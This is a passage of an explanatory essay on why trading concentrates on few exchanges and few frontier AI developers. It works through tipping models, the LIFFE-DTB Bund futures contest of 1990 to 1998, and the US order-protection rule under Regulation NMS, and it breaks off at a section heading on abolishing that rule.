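# Exchange market structure and the concentration of frontier AI development

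## Why exchanges and AI developers tend to be few

A stock exchange is a marketplace for shares in companies, and a futures exchange is one for contracts that fix a price today for a later delivery or payment. Trading in any one share or contract strongly tends to settle on a single exchange, or on one large exchange with a few small rivals. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are also few. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count three, "maybe three and a half".

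Economists have two standard explanations for markets with few firms. Network effects draw users to the same product, because it becomes more valuable to each user as others use it. Economies of scale favour large producers, because their average cost per unit falls as they produce more, whether or not users benefit from each other. Either can lead to the same market shares, but they respond to different remedies, so a rule that opened stock trading to competition might do nothing to increase competition in AI development.

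### What an exchange does

The Federal Reserve's *Section 3—Definitions and Application* reproduces the text of US law that describes an exchange as a body that provides "a market place or facilities for bringing together purchasers and sellers of securities" (tradable claims such as shares and bonds). Most exchanges today do this with a computer that keeps a list of waiting orders. For example, a seller who is willing to wait leaves an offer at $10.02, and a buyer who wants to trade immediately takes the lowest offer on the list.

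Macey and O'Hara, in *Regulating Exchanges and Alternative Trading Systems*, list what an exchange sells to the companies whose shares it trades: liquidity, the monitoring of trading and settling of disputes, standard contracts, and the use of its reputation. A rival can write similar rules and buy similar software, but liquidity, the ease of making a large trade quickly without moving the price, is harder to copy because it comes from the other customers. If the waiting buyers want 10,000 shares at $10.00 and another 40,000 at $9.90, a pension fund that sells 50,000 shares at once gets $9.92 on average. The eight cents a share it loses relative to $10.00 is a cost of trading, just as the exchange's fee is.

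### Why traders go where others trade

In Marco Pagano's formal model (*Trading Volume and Asset Liquidity*, 1989), traders choose between two markets before they know exactly what they will need to trade. Each then has more or less of a risky asset than she expected. Traders dislike risk, so those with too much want to sell and those with too little want to buy. Each trader submits a schedule of how much she would trade at each price, and a market maker picks the price at which the orders balance.

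When more traders use the same exchange, their surpluses and shortages cancel out more completely, which leaves less risk for the group to carry. Each trader's order is also a smaller part of the total, so it moves the price less. But traders can't know in advance how many others will use an exchange, so each has to guess where the others will go, and the others are guessing too.

Pagano found that if two markets cost the same to trade in, everyone ends up in one of them. *Competition/Fragmentation in Equities Markets*, a survey of this literature by Gomber, Sagade and colleagues, explains that an even split is possible in theory, but a small change in expectations is enough to empty one market. If one market had 51 percent of the traders, everyone would prefer to trade there. Two markets can last if one costs more to use but can absorb bigger orders, since large traders will pay extra for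 that. Pagano also found that splitting one market into two leaves traders worse off overall, although he could not conclude this when the alternative to the exchange is a private search for a trading partner.

A made-up case with 100 traders gives a feel for the size of the effect. Suppose each trades one share, and the cost of moving the price is 100/n cents on a trading venue with n traders. (A trading venue is any exchange or other system that matches buyers and sellers.)

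| Traders on venue A and venue B | Cost per share on A (cents) | Cost per share on B (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 51 and 49 | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| 80 and 20 | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| 95 and 5 | 1.05 | 20.00 |
| 100 and 0 | 1.00 | none |

With 80 traders on A and 20 on B, B has to charge 3.75 cents a share less than A to compete. If A's fee is 2 cents, B would have to pay its customers 1.75 cents a share to stay. A trader who moves from B to A saves 3.77 cents a share and raises the cost for the 19 left on B to 5.26 cents, which makes the next departure more likely. When a market shared by rivals moves almost entirely to one of them in this way, economists call it tipping.

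However traders divide between two venues, each venue costs its customers 100 cents in total, so consolidating into one venue cuts the combined cost from 200 cents to 100.

Linking the venues gives traders the same saving without a monopoly. If an order sent to either venue can trade against orders on both, everyone trades with the full pool of 100 and pays 1 cent. Economists and regulators call such links, or equivalent common standards, interoperability. B's customers save 4 cents a share and A's save only a quarter of a cent, while A's owner loses the 3.75-cent advantage that protected its fee. A dominant exchange therefore has good reason to refuse a link that would help traders as a whole, and a regulator may have to require one.

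### What keeps smaller venues alive

Tipping is not inevitable, although the table makes it look that way. Ellison and Fudenberg (2003), in *Knife-Edge or Plateau*, rebuilt Pagano's model with two kinds of trader, expected buyers and expected sellers. A seller who moves to the larger market adds one more seller there and lowers the price she will receive. This effect shrinks as markets grow, but the advantage of the larger market shrinks just as fast, so a model that includes only one of them gives the wrong result. With both included, two markets of quite different sizes can coexist, and tipping happens only when one falls below a critical share.

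With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, that share is 1/2 − 1/(2r), where r = 1 + s + k(s + s²), s measures how unpredictable the traders' holdings are, and k combines their dislike of risk with the riskiness of the asset. In Ellison and Fudenberg's illustration, s is 1 and k is 0.1, so r is 2.2 and the critical share is about 27 percent. If that figure carried over to the 100 traders above, a venue with 30 of them would survive and a venue with 20 would lose them all. As s grows, the critical share rises from near zero, where almost any venue can survive, toward one half, where only venues of nearly equal size can coexist.

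Laboratory evidence leans the other way. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* describes an experiment in which players in markets of four or eight chose between platforms over repeated rounds. The experimenters designed half the markets to tip to one platform and half to support two, but nearly all tipped, even when the platforms were identical. This is weak evidence about exchanges, because eight people can probably settle on the same platform more easily than thousands of traders can, but it suggests that people gather more readily than their immediate payoffs require.

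Trading in the same security is often split across exchanges. *Competition between exchanges* (Cantillon and Yin, 2011) discusses this as the "network externality puzzle". Part of the explanation is that traders want different things. In their survey, Gomber and colleagues point to differences in order size, in patience, and in whether a trader is acting on information or needs cash. Even when trading is split, one exchange can dominate price discovery, the process by which trading works new information into the price. The survey reports a 1995 finding that the New York Stock Exchange accounted for more than 90 percent of price discovery for shares traded both there and on regional exchanges.

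Much also depends on whether traders can multi-home, that is, use several competing suppliers at once. *Market Fragmentation* (Lou and Rahi, 2026) models a share that trades on a growing number of exchanges, where some traders can use all of them and others only one. Each exchange gets thinner as the number rises, so traders who can use only one always lose. Traders who can use all of them can gain, up to a point, by spreading their orders. Within this group, traders with private information about the share's value and those without it gain or lose together.

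Pirrong (2002), in *The Macrostructure of Electronic Financial Markets*, models two profit-seeking electronic exchanges that compete for traders. Costs per trader fall as an exchange grows, so all the trading ends up on one of them. But he assumes that traders coordinate on whichever exchange is cheapest overall, so the winner can charge no more than the extra value traders place on its system. If the two systems are identical, neither exchange earns anything. In the example with 100 traders, A's advantage of 3.75 cents would vanish if all the traders moved to B together and paid 1 cent there. A is therefore protected by the difficulty of moving together. Pirrong counts the cost of organising such a move as a switching cost, and expects exchanges to try to raise it, for instance through loyalty contracts.

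### Why a few producers can supply AI more cheaply

Exchanges also have economies of scale, since computers and staff cost about the same on a busy day as on a quiet one. In AI, fixed costs are the main reason developers tend to be few.

The models behind products such as ChatGPT are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. Goldstein and Salib name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Training requires compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, and more compute has predictably improved performance. Some developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

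*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a developer's costs into a large fixed cost for the initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each use, and a low cost for each answer. It calls this cost structure "a classical example of economies of scale".

Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer costs another 1 cent to produce. A developer that sells 80 billion answers spends 1.25 cents per answer on training, for an average cost of 2.25 cents. A developer that sells 20 billion spends 5 cents per answer on training, for an average cost of 6 cents. The gap is 3.75 cents, the same as between the two trading venues, so costs and market shares alone would not distinguish the two situations.

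A small trading venue and a small AI developer differ in who bears the extra cost of being small. On the small venue, the trader pays the extra 3.75 cents herself because the other traders are elsewhere. The small developer's customer gets the same answer however many other customers there are, so she can switch without waiting for anyone else. The developer's investors bear the extra cost, and can do so for as long as their money lasts. Korinek and Vipra give the example of xAI, which had a model among the top three on a widely used ranking within 17 months of its founding.

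The remedy also differs. Linking the venues eliminated the gap between them, but if a common standard let customers move freely between AI developers, each developer would still have to pay its own $1 billion training bill.

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two, which happens when fixed costs are high enough. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the test is whether C(Q1 + Q2) is less than C(Q1) + C(Q2). In the example, one developer supplies all 100 billion answers for $2 billion, made up of $1 billion for training and $1 billion for the answers. Two developers supplying 80 and 20 billion answers spend $1.8 billion and $1.2 billion, or $3 billion together, because each pays for the same training.

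Goldstein and Salib illustrate the effect on entry with the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls in the world. If someone built a second factory, competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of the building. Two identical AI developers in a price war would likewise end up charging 1 cent an answer and losing $1 billion each.

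They nevertheless deny that AI is a natural monopoly, chiefly because a model that matches the frontier some months late costs a fraction as much to train. If the smaller developer in the example is a follower of this kind and spends $50 million on training, its average cost drops to 1.25 cents, below the leader's 2.25. A single supplier would still save society $50 million, so the formal test for natural monopoly is arguably still met, but that saving no longer keeps competitors out. The leader now faces the difficulty of earning back its $1 billion before cheap imitations arrive.

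AI may also have a network effect. Some legal scholars, as Goldstein and Salib describe them, argue that users supply data that improve the model, which then attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib reply that progress now depends mostly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers inside virtual environments that engineers build. If Goldstein and Salib are right, a large user base protects an AI developer far less than it protects an exchange.

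### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is usually measured with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. The US Department of Justice's guide *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent. The squares of these shares sum to 2,470, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the whole market was at least that high. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. Counting the two as one firm raises the index to at least 4,810, and the formula doesn't determine whether to count them that way.

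The index is also a poor guide to how a market will change. Korinek and Vipra note that by November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind those 2023 shares. Nor does the index show why a market is concentrated. An 80 to 20 split scores 6,800 for both the two trading venues and the two AI developers, although a link would transform the first market and barely affect the second. The index also doesn't capture multi-homing, so a customer who spends most of her budget with one developer but keeps accounts with two others is counted the same way as one who can't switch.

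### Four questions to ask of each market

Four questions pick up what the index leaves out, and they apply equally to an exchange, an AI developer or a chip supplier.

Network effects and economies of scale can both make users or producers gather. A network effect is at work when customers would lose by moving alone. If they could leave freely but a smaller producer could not cover its fixed costs, the cause is economies of scale. Many markets have some of both.

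In Lou and Rahi's model, who is harmed when trading splits across exchanges depends on whether users can multi-home, meaning use more than one supplier at once. Multi-homing also matters for whether a market tips to a single supplier, since a customer who already uses two suppliers can shift her business between them without first persuading anyone else.

Rules can pool the orders of rival venues, which removes the small venue's handicap in the example. Fair-access rules require a supplier to serve all qualified customers on published terms without unfair discrimination. By itself, a fair-access rule leaves all 100 traders where they are and changes only the terms on which the dominant venue serves them.

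Competition in one business can leave the profits in a neighbouring one. Korinek and Vipra found that in 2024 AI developers' prices barely covered the cost of producing answers, while Nvidia sold nearly all the data-centre chips of the kind those developers needed.

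## How Bund futures trading moved from London to Frankfurt, 1990 to 1998

A Bund is a long-term German government bond, and Bund futures are contracts for its delivery on one of four dates a year. Banks and fund managers use these contracts to protect themselves against changes in interest rates, and speculators use them to bet on those changes. Bund futures were traded in London at the start of the 1990s, but by October 1998 practically all the trading had moved to Frankfurt. The episode, known as the Battle of the Bund, is the main counterexample to the view that no rival can take a market from an exchange that already has liquidity.

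### Launch and stalemate

The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) introduced its Bund futures contract in September 1988. Its members traded by open outcry, shouting prices to each other on a trading floor. Cantillon and Yin (2007) report in *How and When Do Markets Tip?* that the Bund became LIFFE's biggest contract within about 18 months, and that German banks supplied up to a sixth of the volume.

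Seventeen German banks that wanted a market at home founded the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in Frankfurt in January 1990. It used screen trading from the start, and on 23 November it launched a Bund contract almost identical to LIFFE's. The first days were disappointing, with few orders, mostly from German banks. A trader who moved to DTB while others stayed at LIFFE would have given up LIFFE's liquidity.

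In mid-1991 the leading banks with a stake in DTB moved together by signing a gentlemen's agreement to act as market makers, dealers who stand ready to buy or sell at any time. DTB's share of trading reached almost 20 percent by mid-July, and in November the banks committed to specific volume targets.

Very little changed over the next five years. This fits Ellison and Fudenberg's version of Pagano's model, which allows two unequal markets to coexist, better than a simple reading of the original, in which traders abandon the smaller of two equally costly markets. The two exchanges also suited different traders. Orders on LIFFE were more than twice as large on average, and business tended to move there when prices were volatile.

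The shares up to 1996 in the table below come from Cantillon and Yin. Most of the later ones come from Pirrong's 2005 working paper, *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*, which preceded his 2015 journal article of the same name.

| Date | DTB's share of Bund futures trading | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| July 1991 | almost 20% | German banks agree to act as market makers |
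| 1992 to 1996 | about 30% | Regulators open access from abroad, 1994 to 1996 |
| January 1997 | about 35% | DTB terminals spread outside Germany |
| December 1997 | 40% to nearly 50% | Both exchanges have waived trading fees |
| July 1998 | more than 95% | DTB has capped its fees |
| October 1998 | more than 99.9% | LIFFE's Bund trading is all but over |

The sources disagree about DTB's share of Bund futures trading at the end of 1997. Pirrong puts it at 40 percent in December, while Cantillon and Yin report that DTB and LIFFE were almost level. Cantillon and Yin are probably right, because Pirrong also reports that LIFFE lost about 1.1 percentage points a month during 1997, which would put DTB at about 47 percent.

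### Access, fees and free software

DTB could in principle put a screen anywhere, but national regulators decided who was allowed to use one. At first only firms with an office in Germany could join. In September 1994, members of the French futures exchange and Dutch firms trading for their own account gained access. The European Union's Investment Services Directive came into force in January 1996 and allowed an exchange or trading firm authorised in one member state to operate in all the others.

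On 29 February 1996 the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, issued a "no-action letter" that in effect promised not to pursue DTB for placing terminals in the United States. According to its press release, the agency had never before considered such a request from a foreign exchange (CFTC, 1996). Pirrong dates the US permission to March 1997, a year after the letter.

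The directive covered LIFFE too, but LIFFE traded on a floor, so its members still needed staff in London. The rule that let an Italian firm trade on DTB from its own desk therefore did little for LIFFE.

During 1996 DTB installed access points in Amsterdam, Chicago and Zurich. By October 1997 ten US brokerage firms had DTB terminals, and the US accounted for 18 percent of DTB's Bund volume. According to a 2006 CFTC notice, the CFTC reconsidered in June 1998 and stopped most new US terminals while it prepared rules on foreign exchanges. By then LIFFE's share of Bund futures trading had already fallen below a fifth.

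Price competition began late but developed quickly. In August 1997 DTB extended its trading hours to match LIFFE's, and on 1 September it waived its trading fee on the Bund. LIFFE did the same on 18 September. When the waivers ended on 31 December, DTB dropped its admission fee of 102,000 Deutschmarks and its annual fee of 34,000. It also capped each user's trading fees at 4,500 marks, so users who reached the cap paid no trading fees on further contracts. LIFFE did not cut its standard fee until 27 March 1998, when it lowered it from 42 pence a contract to 25 pence.

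By then the market was already tipping toward DTB. DTB gained 17 percentage points of market share in January 1998, its largest monthly gain, and LIFFE then lost an average of 8 points a month until July. DTB wrote to LIFFE's members offering a free computer and its trading software to anyone willing to trade in Frankfurt. It also advertised in newspapers, offering LIFFE its trading system at no charge.

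### Newcomers or switchers

Wider access, cheaper trading and loyal German banks all helped DTB in the same decade, so the order of events doesn't show which mattered most. Cantillon and Yin tried to separate these effects by looking at who joined each exchange. They took both exchanges' membership records from January 1990 to December 1999, traced 732 trading offices to 578 parent groups, and determined whether each group belonged to LIFFE, DTB, both or neither in each month. They couldn't observe how much each group traded.

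They considered four explanations:

- Traders with small orders, who need less liquidity, went to DTB for its lower costs and eventually made it liquid enough for everyone else.
- DTB's other products drew in traders who then used its Bund contract as well. Its future on medium-term German bonds was a success, while LIFFE's version failed.
- Cheaper access from abroad allowed firms that had traded through brokers to become members themselves.
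- German banks moved for political reasons. One participant told Cantillon and Yin that the banks "had a gun on their heads".

DTB's new members should have come mostly from LIFFE if products or politics caused the move, and from outside both exchanges if access did. Among groups that belonged to neither exchange, 285 joined DTB and 76 joined LIFFE. At most 75 LIFFE groups joined DTB, and no more than 11 of them gave up LIFFE. The 285 is somewhat inflated because about 50 groups joined when DTB opened, months before it had a Bund contract, but the margin is still wide without them.

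Cantillon and Yin found no sign of national bias in exchange membership either. Investment banks based in Germany leaned towards LIFFE more than American ones did. But the gentlemen's agreement was a promise about trading volume, so this result doesn't show that the banks' support was unimportant.

To measure the cost of joining, they built a model in which each group chooses every month the membership that earns it the most. A joining cost discourages a group from entering but doesn't affect whether it leaves, so the model can distinguish it from the running costs of membership. Since the admission fee was a known sum, its estimated effect can be used to put a monetary value on everything else that put firms off, such as opening an office or training staff.

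In one version of the model, each mark of admission fee reduces the appeal of joining by 0.0000298 units. For a firm elsewhere in the EU, the other barriers reduced it by 10.87 units just before the directive and 8.75 units after it, equivalent to fees of about 365,000 and 294,000 marks. Cantillon and Yin put these hidden costs at three to four times the admission fee.

Cantillon and Yin concluded in 2007 that DTB won mainly because wider access brought in new members, and that liquidity and product range mattered less. They rightly called the results preliminary. Their model implausibly implied that higher trading fees made an exchange more attractive, and its estimates for liquidity depended on how they set it up.

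### The later drafts reverse the finding on access

In a June 2008 draft, Cantillon and Yin wrote that deregulation "did not help DTB much". The fullest account of why is in their January 2010 draft, which covers 518 groups. They used their model to simulate the decade, changing one factor at a time. When they held joining costs at their 1990 level, as if no regulator had opened access, DTB had barely fewer members. When they removed DTB's admission fee, it reached half of all memberships at least a year and a half sooner.

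Banning dual membership would have had the largest effect, bringing DTB to half the market almost four years sooner. Cantillon and Yin concluded that dual membership delayed the tipping by a few years. It made joining DTB easier, but it also let traders keep their LIFFE memberships, and by the end of the decade about 70 percent of LIFFE's remaining members also belonged to DTB. The result is surprising because economists usually expect multi-homing to help a new entrant, since customers can try it without giving up the incumbent.

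The 2010 draft is marked incomplete, and its simulations leave out a feedback effect that probably matters. Having fewer members would reduce later trading, which would discourage others from joining.

A count of members can also miss the effect of access on trading volume. Ten US brokerage firms were a small part of several hundred groups, yet the US supplied 18 percent of DTB's Bund volume by October 1997. Pirrong treats that figure as an upper limit on what the terminals added, because US firms might have sent some of that business to Frankfurt without them. Access therefore probably mattered more for trading than the 2010 draft suggests, though less than Cantillon and Yin thought in 2007. Access also worked slowly, since DTB's share hardly changed in 1996, when both the directive and the US letter took effect.

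### What it cost to trade on each exchange

Pirrong studied prices instead of memberships, using records of individual trades from January 1997 to August 1998. He first estimated the spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell. Spreads on the two exchanges differed little until LIFFE's share had fallen below 20 percent, so traders who left before then were not avoiding wider spreads in London.

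Pirrong then estimated how far an order of a given size moved the price. LIFFE's records of trade sizes were unreliable, so he inferred them by simulation, which he thinks exaggerates the differences for large orders. In October 1997 an order for 100 contracts still cost about $4 a contract less on LIFFE, even after fees. The gap closed in November. After DTB's price cut in January 1998, a large trader saved about 50 cents a contract by trading in Frankfurt, and by March the saving on an order for 200 contracts was $6 a contract. He concludes that a cost difference of around 3 percent was enough to tip the market.

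These figures leave out brokers' costs, which were also lower on DTB. An open outcry exchange needs a broker on the floor as well as one who talks to the client, and Price Waterhouse estimated that a trade cost about three times as much to carry out this way as on screens.

Pirrong's results also help explain how DTB could come so close with a minority of the trading. He found that the price impact of an order was only slightly larger at 120,000 contracts a day than at 200,000, but rose steeply as volume fell towards 40,000. Bund trading grew more than tenfold during the 1990s, so a share that had once given an exchange a thin market later gave it a fairly deep one.

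In their 2010 draft, by contrast, Cantillon and Yin estimated how much less DTB had to charge per contract to compensate a typical trader for its lower liquidity. The discount rose from 0.24 marks in January 1991 to 0.71 marks in January 1997, more than DTB's average fee of 0.52 marks, and then fell to 0.04 marks by January 1998. But their model treats every additional contract of volume as equally valuable, so LIFFE's advantage grows automatically as the market grows. If Pirrong is right that the benefit levels off, the advantage was already shrinking.

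The same levelling off limited what traders gained when all trading moved to one exchange. Once the Frankfurt exchange had the whole market, its spreads were slightly wider than LIFFE's had been in early 1997. It had won with a cheaper system and lower fees, without offering better liquidity than LIFFE had at its best.

### Whether an incumbent's liquidity can be overcome

DTB overcame LIFFE's advantage in liquidity, but with unusual help. Its founders were banks that controlled large flows of orders and could send them to Frankfurt while trading there was still expensive. German members accounted for about 81 percent of DTB's volume across all its products in 1997. They kept the exchange going through the years when its share of Bund futures trading was stuck at 30 percent, and Pirrong doubts that it would ever have become liquid enough without them for a price cut to matter. LIFFE also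 helped by waiting almost three months to respond to DTB's price cut of January 1998.

Pirrong argues that an entrant needs both committed orders and an incumbent that is slow to respond, and that tipping should therefore be "the exception, rather than the rule". He is generalising from one success and a couple of failed attempts in the United States, so it's hard to know whether both conditions are necessary. The later record is at least consistent with his view. Cantillon and Yin wrote in 2008 that no exchange had repeated the complete shift, and *Battle Of The Bund II At A Cinema Near You Soon* (Jones, 2015) found that "nothing similar has been seen since". *NYSE Liffe challenges Eurex with German govt bond futures* (Parsons and Watkins) reported that LIFFE, under new owners, planned to launch German bond futures again 15 years after losing the Bund.

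The contest gave traders several months of free trading and permanently cheaper access, but it left them with only one exchange for Bund futures. DTB merged with its Swiss counterpart in 1998 to form Eurex, which still had the entire market in 2005. The directive and the CFTC's letter had let more firms trade on the Frankfurt exchange, but orders in London could not trade against orders in Frankfurt, so traders still gained by gathering on one exchange.

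## US stock trading under the order-protection rule, 2005 to 2026

Since 1975, US law has aimed to let many exchanges trade the same share while giving traders the link that the two Bund exchanges lacked, so that a buyer on one exchange can reach a better price on another. The main rule supporting this link is Rule 611, the order-protection rule, which stops a stock venue from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed at another exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted the rule in 2005 and proposed abolishing it in June 2026.

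### How US rules linked the exchanges

In 1975 Congress instructed the SEC to help build a "national market system" for shares. According to the SEC's 2026 proposal to abolish the order-protection rule, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS*, Congress wanted efficient trading, fair competition among brokers and exchanges, public prices and the best available execution of investors' orders. It also wanted investors' orders to be able to trade with each other without a dealer.

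Over the next three decades, the SEC and the exchanges set up a shared feed of prices and completed trades, and a network called the Intermarket Trading System that carried orders between exchanges. The network was slow, as an exchange generally had up to 30 seconds to respond to an order from another exchange. At the time of the 2005 reform, one exchange still handled about 80 percent of trading in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE).

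The 2005 reform, Regulation National Market System (NMS), came into force for shares in August 2007. *Equity Market Structure Regulation* (Mahoney, 2020) reduces the national market system to three principles. Exchanges send their best prices to a central processor, which sells the combined data. No trading venue may execute a trade at a price worse than the best one in that data. Any exchange may trade any public company's shares.

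The SEC wanted exchanges to compete with each other for customers on fees and service, while orders competed across all exchanges, so that the seller asking the lowest price on any of them would get the next buyer. On a single dominant exchange, orders compete automatically, but the exchange has no rival to hold down its fees. Two commissioners dissented from the 2005 decision, and one of them, Paul Atkins, now chairs the SEC.

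### One buy order on two exchanges

Suppose two exchanges display these offers to sell the same share:

| | Exchange A | Exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| Best offer | 300 shares at $10.02 | 200 shares at $10.01 |
| Next offer | 700 shares at $10.04 | 500 shares at $10.03 |

A broker sends exchange A an order to buy 1,000 shares at up to $10.04. If nothing linked the exchanges, A could fill the whole order from the sell orders on its own list, and the buyer would pay $10,034.

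Under Rule 611, A can't sell at $10.02 while B displays $10.01, because that would be a trade-through. A has to return the order to the broker or send 200 shares of it to B. Once B's 200 shares are gone, A can sell its 300 at $10.02. By then B's best offer is $10.03, so the last 500 shares have to come from B as well. The buyer pays $10,023, the lowest possible total if no prices change along the way.

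That condition matters to large investors, because traders who see the purchases on A and B may guess that more are coming and raise their offers. A broker who wants to trade quickly can therefore use an exception for "intermarket sweep orders". The broker sends an order for 200 shares to B and, at the same moment, one for 800 shares to A, marked to allow A to ignore B's prices. The buyer gets all 1,000 shares at once and pays $10,028. This is $5 more than the slower route, because the exception requires the broker to take only B's best offer and not the 500 shares behind it.

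Rule 611 protects only the best price on each exchange, and normally only for a "round lot", which is 100 shares for most stocks. It has eight other exceptions, including one for prices that changed within the previous second and another for exchanges with system failures. The SEC also capped the fee for trading against a displayed price at 0.3 cents a share, so that an exchange couldn't use its protected price to overcharge.

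The rule also allows any venue to match the best price. A dealer who holds the buyer's order can sell her 200 shares at $10.01 from his own holdings, and the seller on exchange B who set that price does not get the trade. Mahoney argues that this free riding weakens the incentive to post good prices publicly.

### More exchanges, but few owners

NYSE and Nasdaq together handled about 95 percent of US share trading in 2000 and less than 30 percent by 2016, according to figures from the finance scholars Haslag and Ringgenberg, cited by Lou and Rahi. In 2005, shares traded on eight exchanges and on Nasdaq, which was not yet legally an exchange. By June 2026 there were 17 exchanges, and the SEC had approved three more that had not yet opened.

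| | February 2005 | February 2014 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded off exchange, NYSE-listed shares | 13.0% | 34.6% | 47% |
| Traded off exchange, Nasdaq-listed shares | 29.4% | 38.6% | 51.9% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index, NYSE-listed shares | 8,240 | 1,840 | 2,500 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index, Nasdaq-listed shares | 2,820 | 2,460 | 2,340 |

The index figures cover only venues that display prices. The SEC reports them on a reversed scale from 0 to 1, and the table converts them to the usual one. They show that a near-monopoly in NYSE-listed shares broke up between 2005 and 2014. Trading then became somewhat more concentrated again, even as new exchanges opened, most of them tiny. In January 2026 the three largest exchanges had more than 30 percent of all trading by value, and ten of the other fourteen had less than 1 percent each.

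Ownership is more concentrated than these figures show. NYSE's parent company runs five exchanges, Cboe four and Nasdaq three, and the other five are independent. If all 17 had equal shares, the index would be 588 with each exchange counted separately and 1,903 with each family counted as one firm, which is just above the Justice Department's threshold for a highly concentrated market. Combining the shares of two firms always raises the index, so the actual index by family must be higher than the 2,340 and 2,500 in the table.

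Half of all trading now takes place off exchanges, on private matching platforms or with dealers who fill orders themselves. Exchanges handled 53 percent of trading in NYSE-listed shares, and measured against all of that trading, they contribute only about 700 points to the concentration index. The rest of the total depends on how concentrated the dealers and platforms are.

The SEC now attributes the number of exchanges partly to Rule 611. If a new exchange displays the best price even occasionally, a broker without a connection to it must either pay another broker to reach that price or wait for it to disappear. The SEC calls this an "interference cost". In January 2026, 36 brokers, each connected to at least 14 of the 17 exchanges, handled 92 percent of exchange trading by value. On the 33 private platforms, whose prices the rule does not protect, most trading came from brokers connected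 to between 15 and 19 of them. The comparison is loose because these platforms rarely display prices and most may turn customers away, but it suggests that brokers join some exchanges they would otherwise skip.

The formula for sharing income from the central price feed also encouraged entry, because it rewards exchanges for displaying good prices as well as for trading. Five of the ten exchanges added since 2005 already existed as trading platforms with a different legal status, so part of the increase is reclassification.

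### Who gained from the split

Early studies of Regulation NMS reached opposite conclusions. O'Hara and Ye (2011) compared matched stocks with more and less fragmented trading during January 2008, a few months after the rules took effect. The more fragmented stocks had lower spreads and faster execution but showed some sign of higher short-term volatility. Chung and Chuwonganant (2012) compared matched stocks before and after the rules took effect and found wider spreads, slower execution and fewer shares on offer at the displayed prices.

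Haslag and Ringgenberg (2017), in a working draft titled *The demise of the NYSE and NASDAQ*, traced much of the conflict to company size. In daily data from 1996 to 2014, a one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation was associated with spreads that were 2.2 percent lower on average but 22.7 percent higher among the smallest companies.

Those are correlations, and computerised trading grew over the same years. Haslag and Ringgenberg also compared changes across shares between April and December 2007, around the date the rules took effect. In another test, covering 1999 to 2013, they used the number of US trading venues to predict how fragmented each share's trading would be. Venues don't open because of the quality of trading in one small company, so this test is less likely to confuse cause and effect. It doesn't fully rule out the effect of computerised trading, which could have helped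 large companies' shares more than small ones' regardless of fragmentation, but all the tests gave results in the same direction.

In the published version of *The Demise of the NYSE and Nasdaq*, Haslag and Ringgenberg (2023) conclude more cautiously that trading conditions improved overall during the period, but that the largest stocks got most of the improvement and small stocks did relatively worse. Trading conditions for small stocks may still have improved a little.

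The example of the two exchanges helps explain why small stocks might suffer. Few people trade them, so each exchange has few shares on offer at its best price, and the rule protects only those shares. A buyer has to go to several exchanges to fill even a modest order, and other traders can react before it is filled. Consistent with this, the 2017 draft found that brokers used sweep orders more in small stocks when trading was more fragmented.

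Fragmentation can also raise spreads because a dealer who displays offers on several exchanges has to update all of them when prices move, and faster traders profit from any that are out of date. Dealers widen their spreads to cover the loss. In *Trading in Fragmented Markets*, Baldauf and Mollner (2021) modeled this effect together with the lower fees that competition between exchanges brings, and estimated the model with order data for an Australian security. They predicted that the spread would be 23 percent lower with a single monopoly exchange than with the two exchanges that existed. This is a model's prediction for one security, so it is weak evidence of how the costs and benefits balance for an American share with ten times as many traders.

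Differences in the samples account for part of the disagreement. Chung and Chuwonganant gave small companies more weight than O'Hara and Ye did. Timing probably also contributed, because credit markets seized up in the same month the rules took effect, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effects of the two events.

A study's findings also depend on whether it measures one exchange or the whole market. Brokers and dealers opened the exchange MEMX in 2020, and Guo and Jain (2023) found that its entry reduced liquidity on the existing exchanges. A broker connected to every exchange could still have been better off.

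Lou and Rahi offer an explanation for the difference between large and small shares. The gains they found for traders who can use every exchange arise only in shares with enough traders and little private information about their value. Prices keep becoming more informative for a while after those gains start to shrink. A share that is already hard to trade on a single exchange becomes harder to trade as soon as its trading is split between exchanges.

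### Europe without order protection

The European Union opened share trading to competition in the same year as the United States, but without an order-protection rule. The Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID) took effect in 2007 and replaced the directive that had let the DTB place its screens across the EU. MiFID abolished the "concentration rule", under which shares had to trade on the main exchange of their home country. Brokers have a general duty to get the best result for their clients, but they decide which exchanges to check.

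Trading also fragmented in Europe, and the studies that Lou and Rahi survey found effects similar to the American ones. Gresse (2017) and Lausen and colleagues (2022) found that fragmentation improved liquidity for large European companies and reduced it for small ones. Degryse and colleagues (2015) followed Dutch shares from 2007 to 2009 and found that the number of shares on offer across all exchanges rose with fragmentation at first, then fell. The peak came later for large companies. Liquidity on the main exchange itself declined.

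Europe's experience makes it hard to blame Rule 611 for most of the fragmentation in the United States or for the poor results in small shares. It also suggests that a market without such a rule need not collapse back into one exchange. Brokers whose software checks several exchanges can keep rival exchanges in business without one, much as multi-homing does in the models.

### The proposal to abolish the rule

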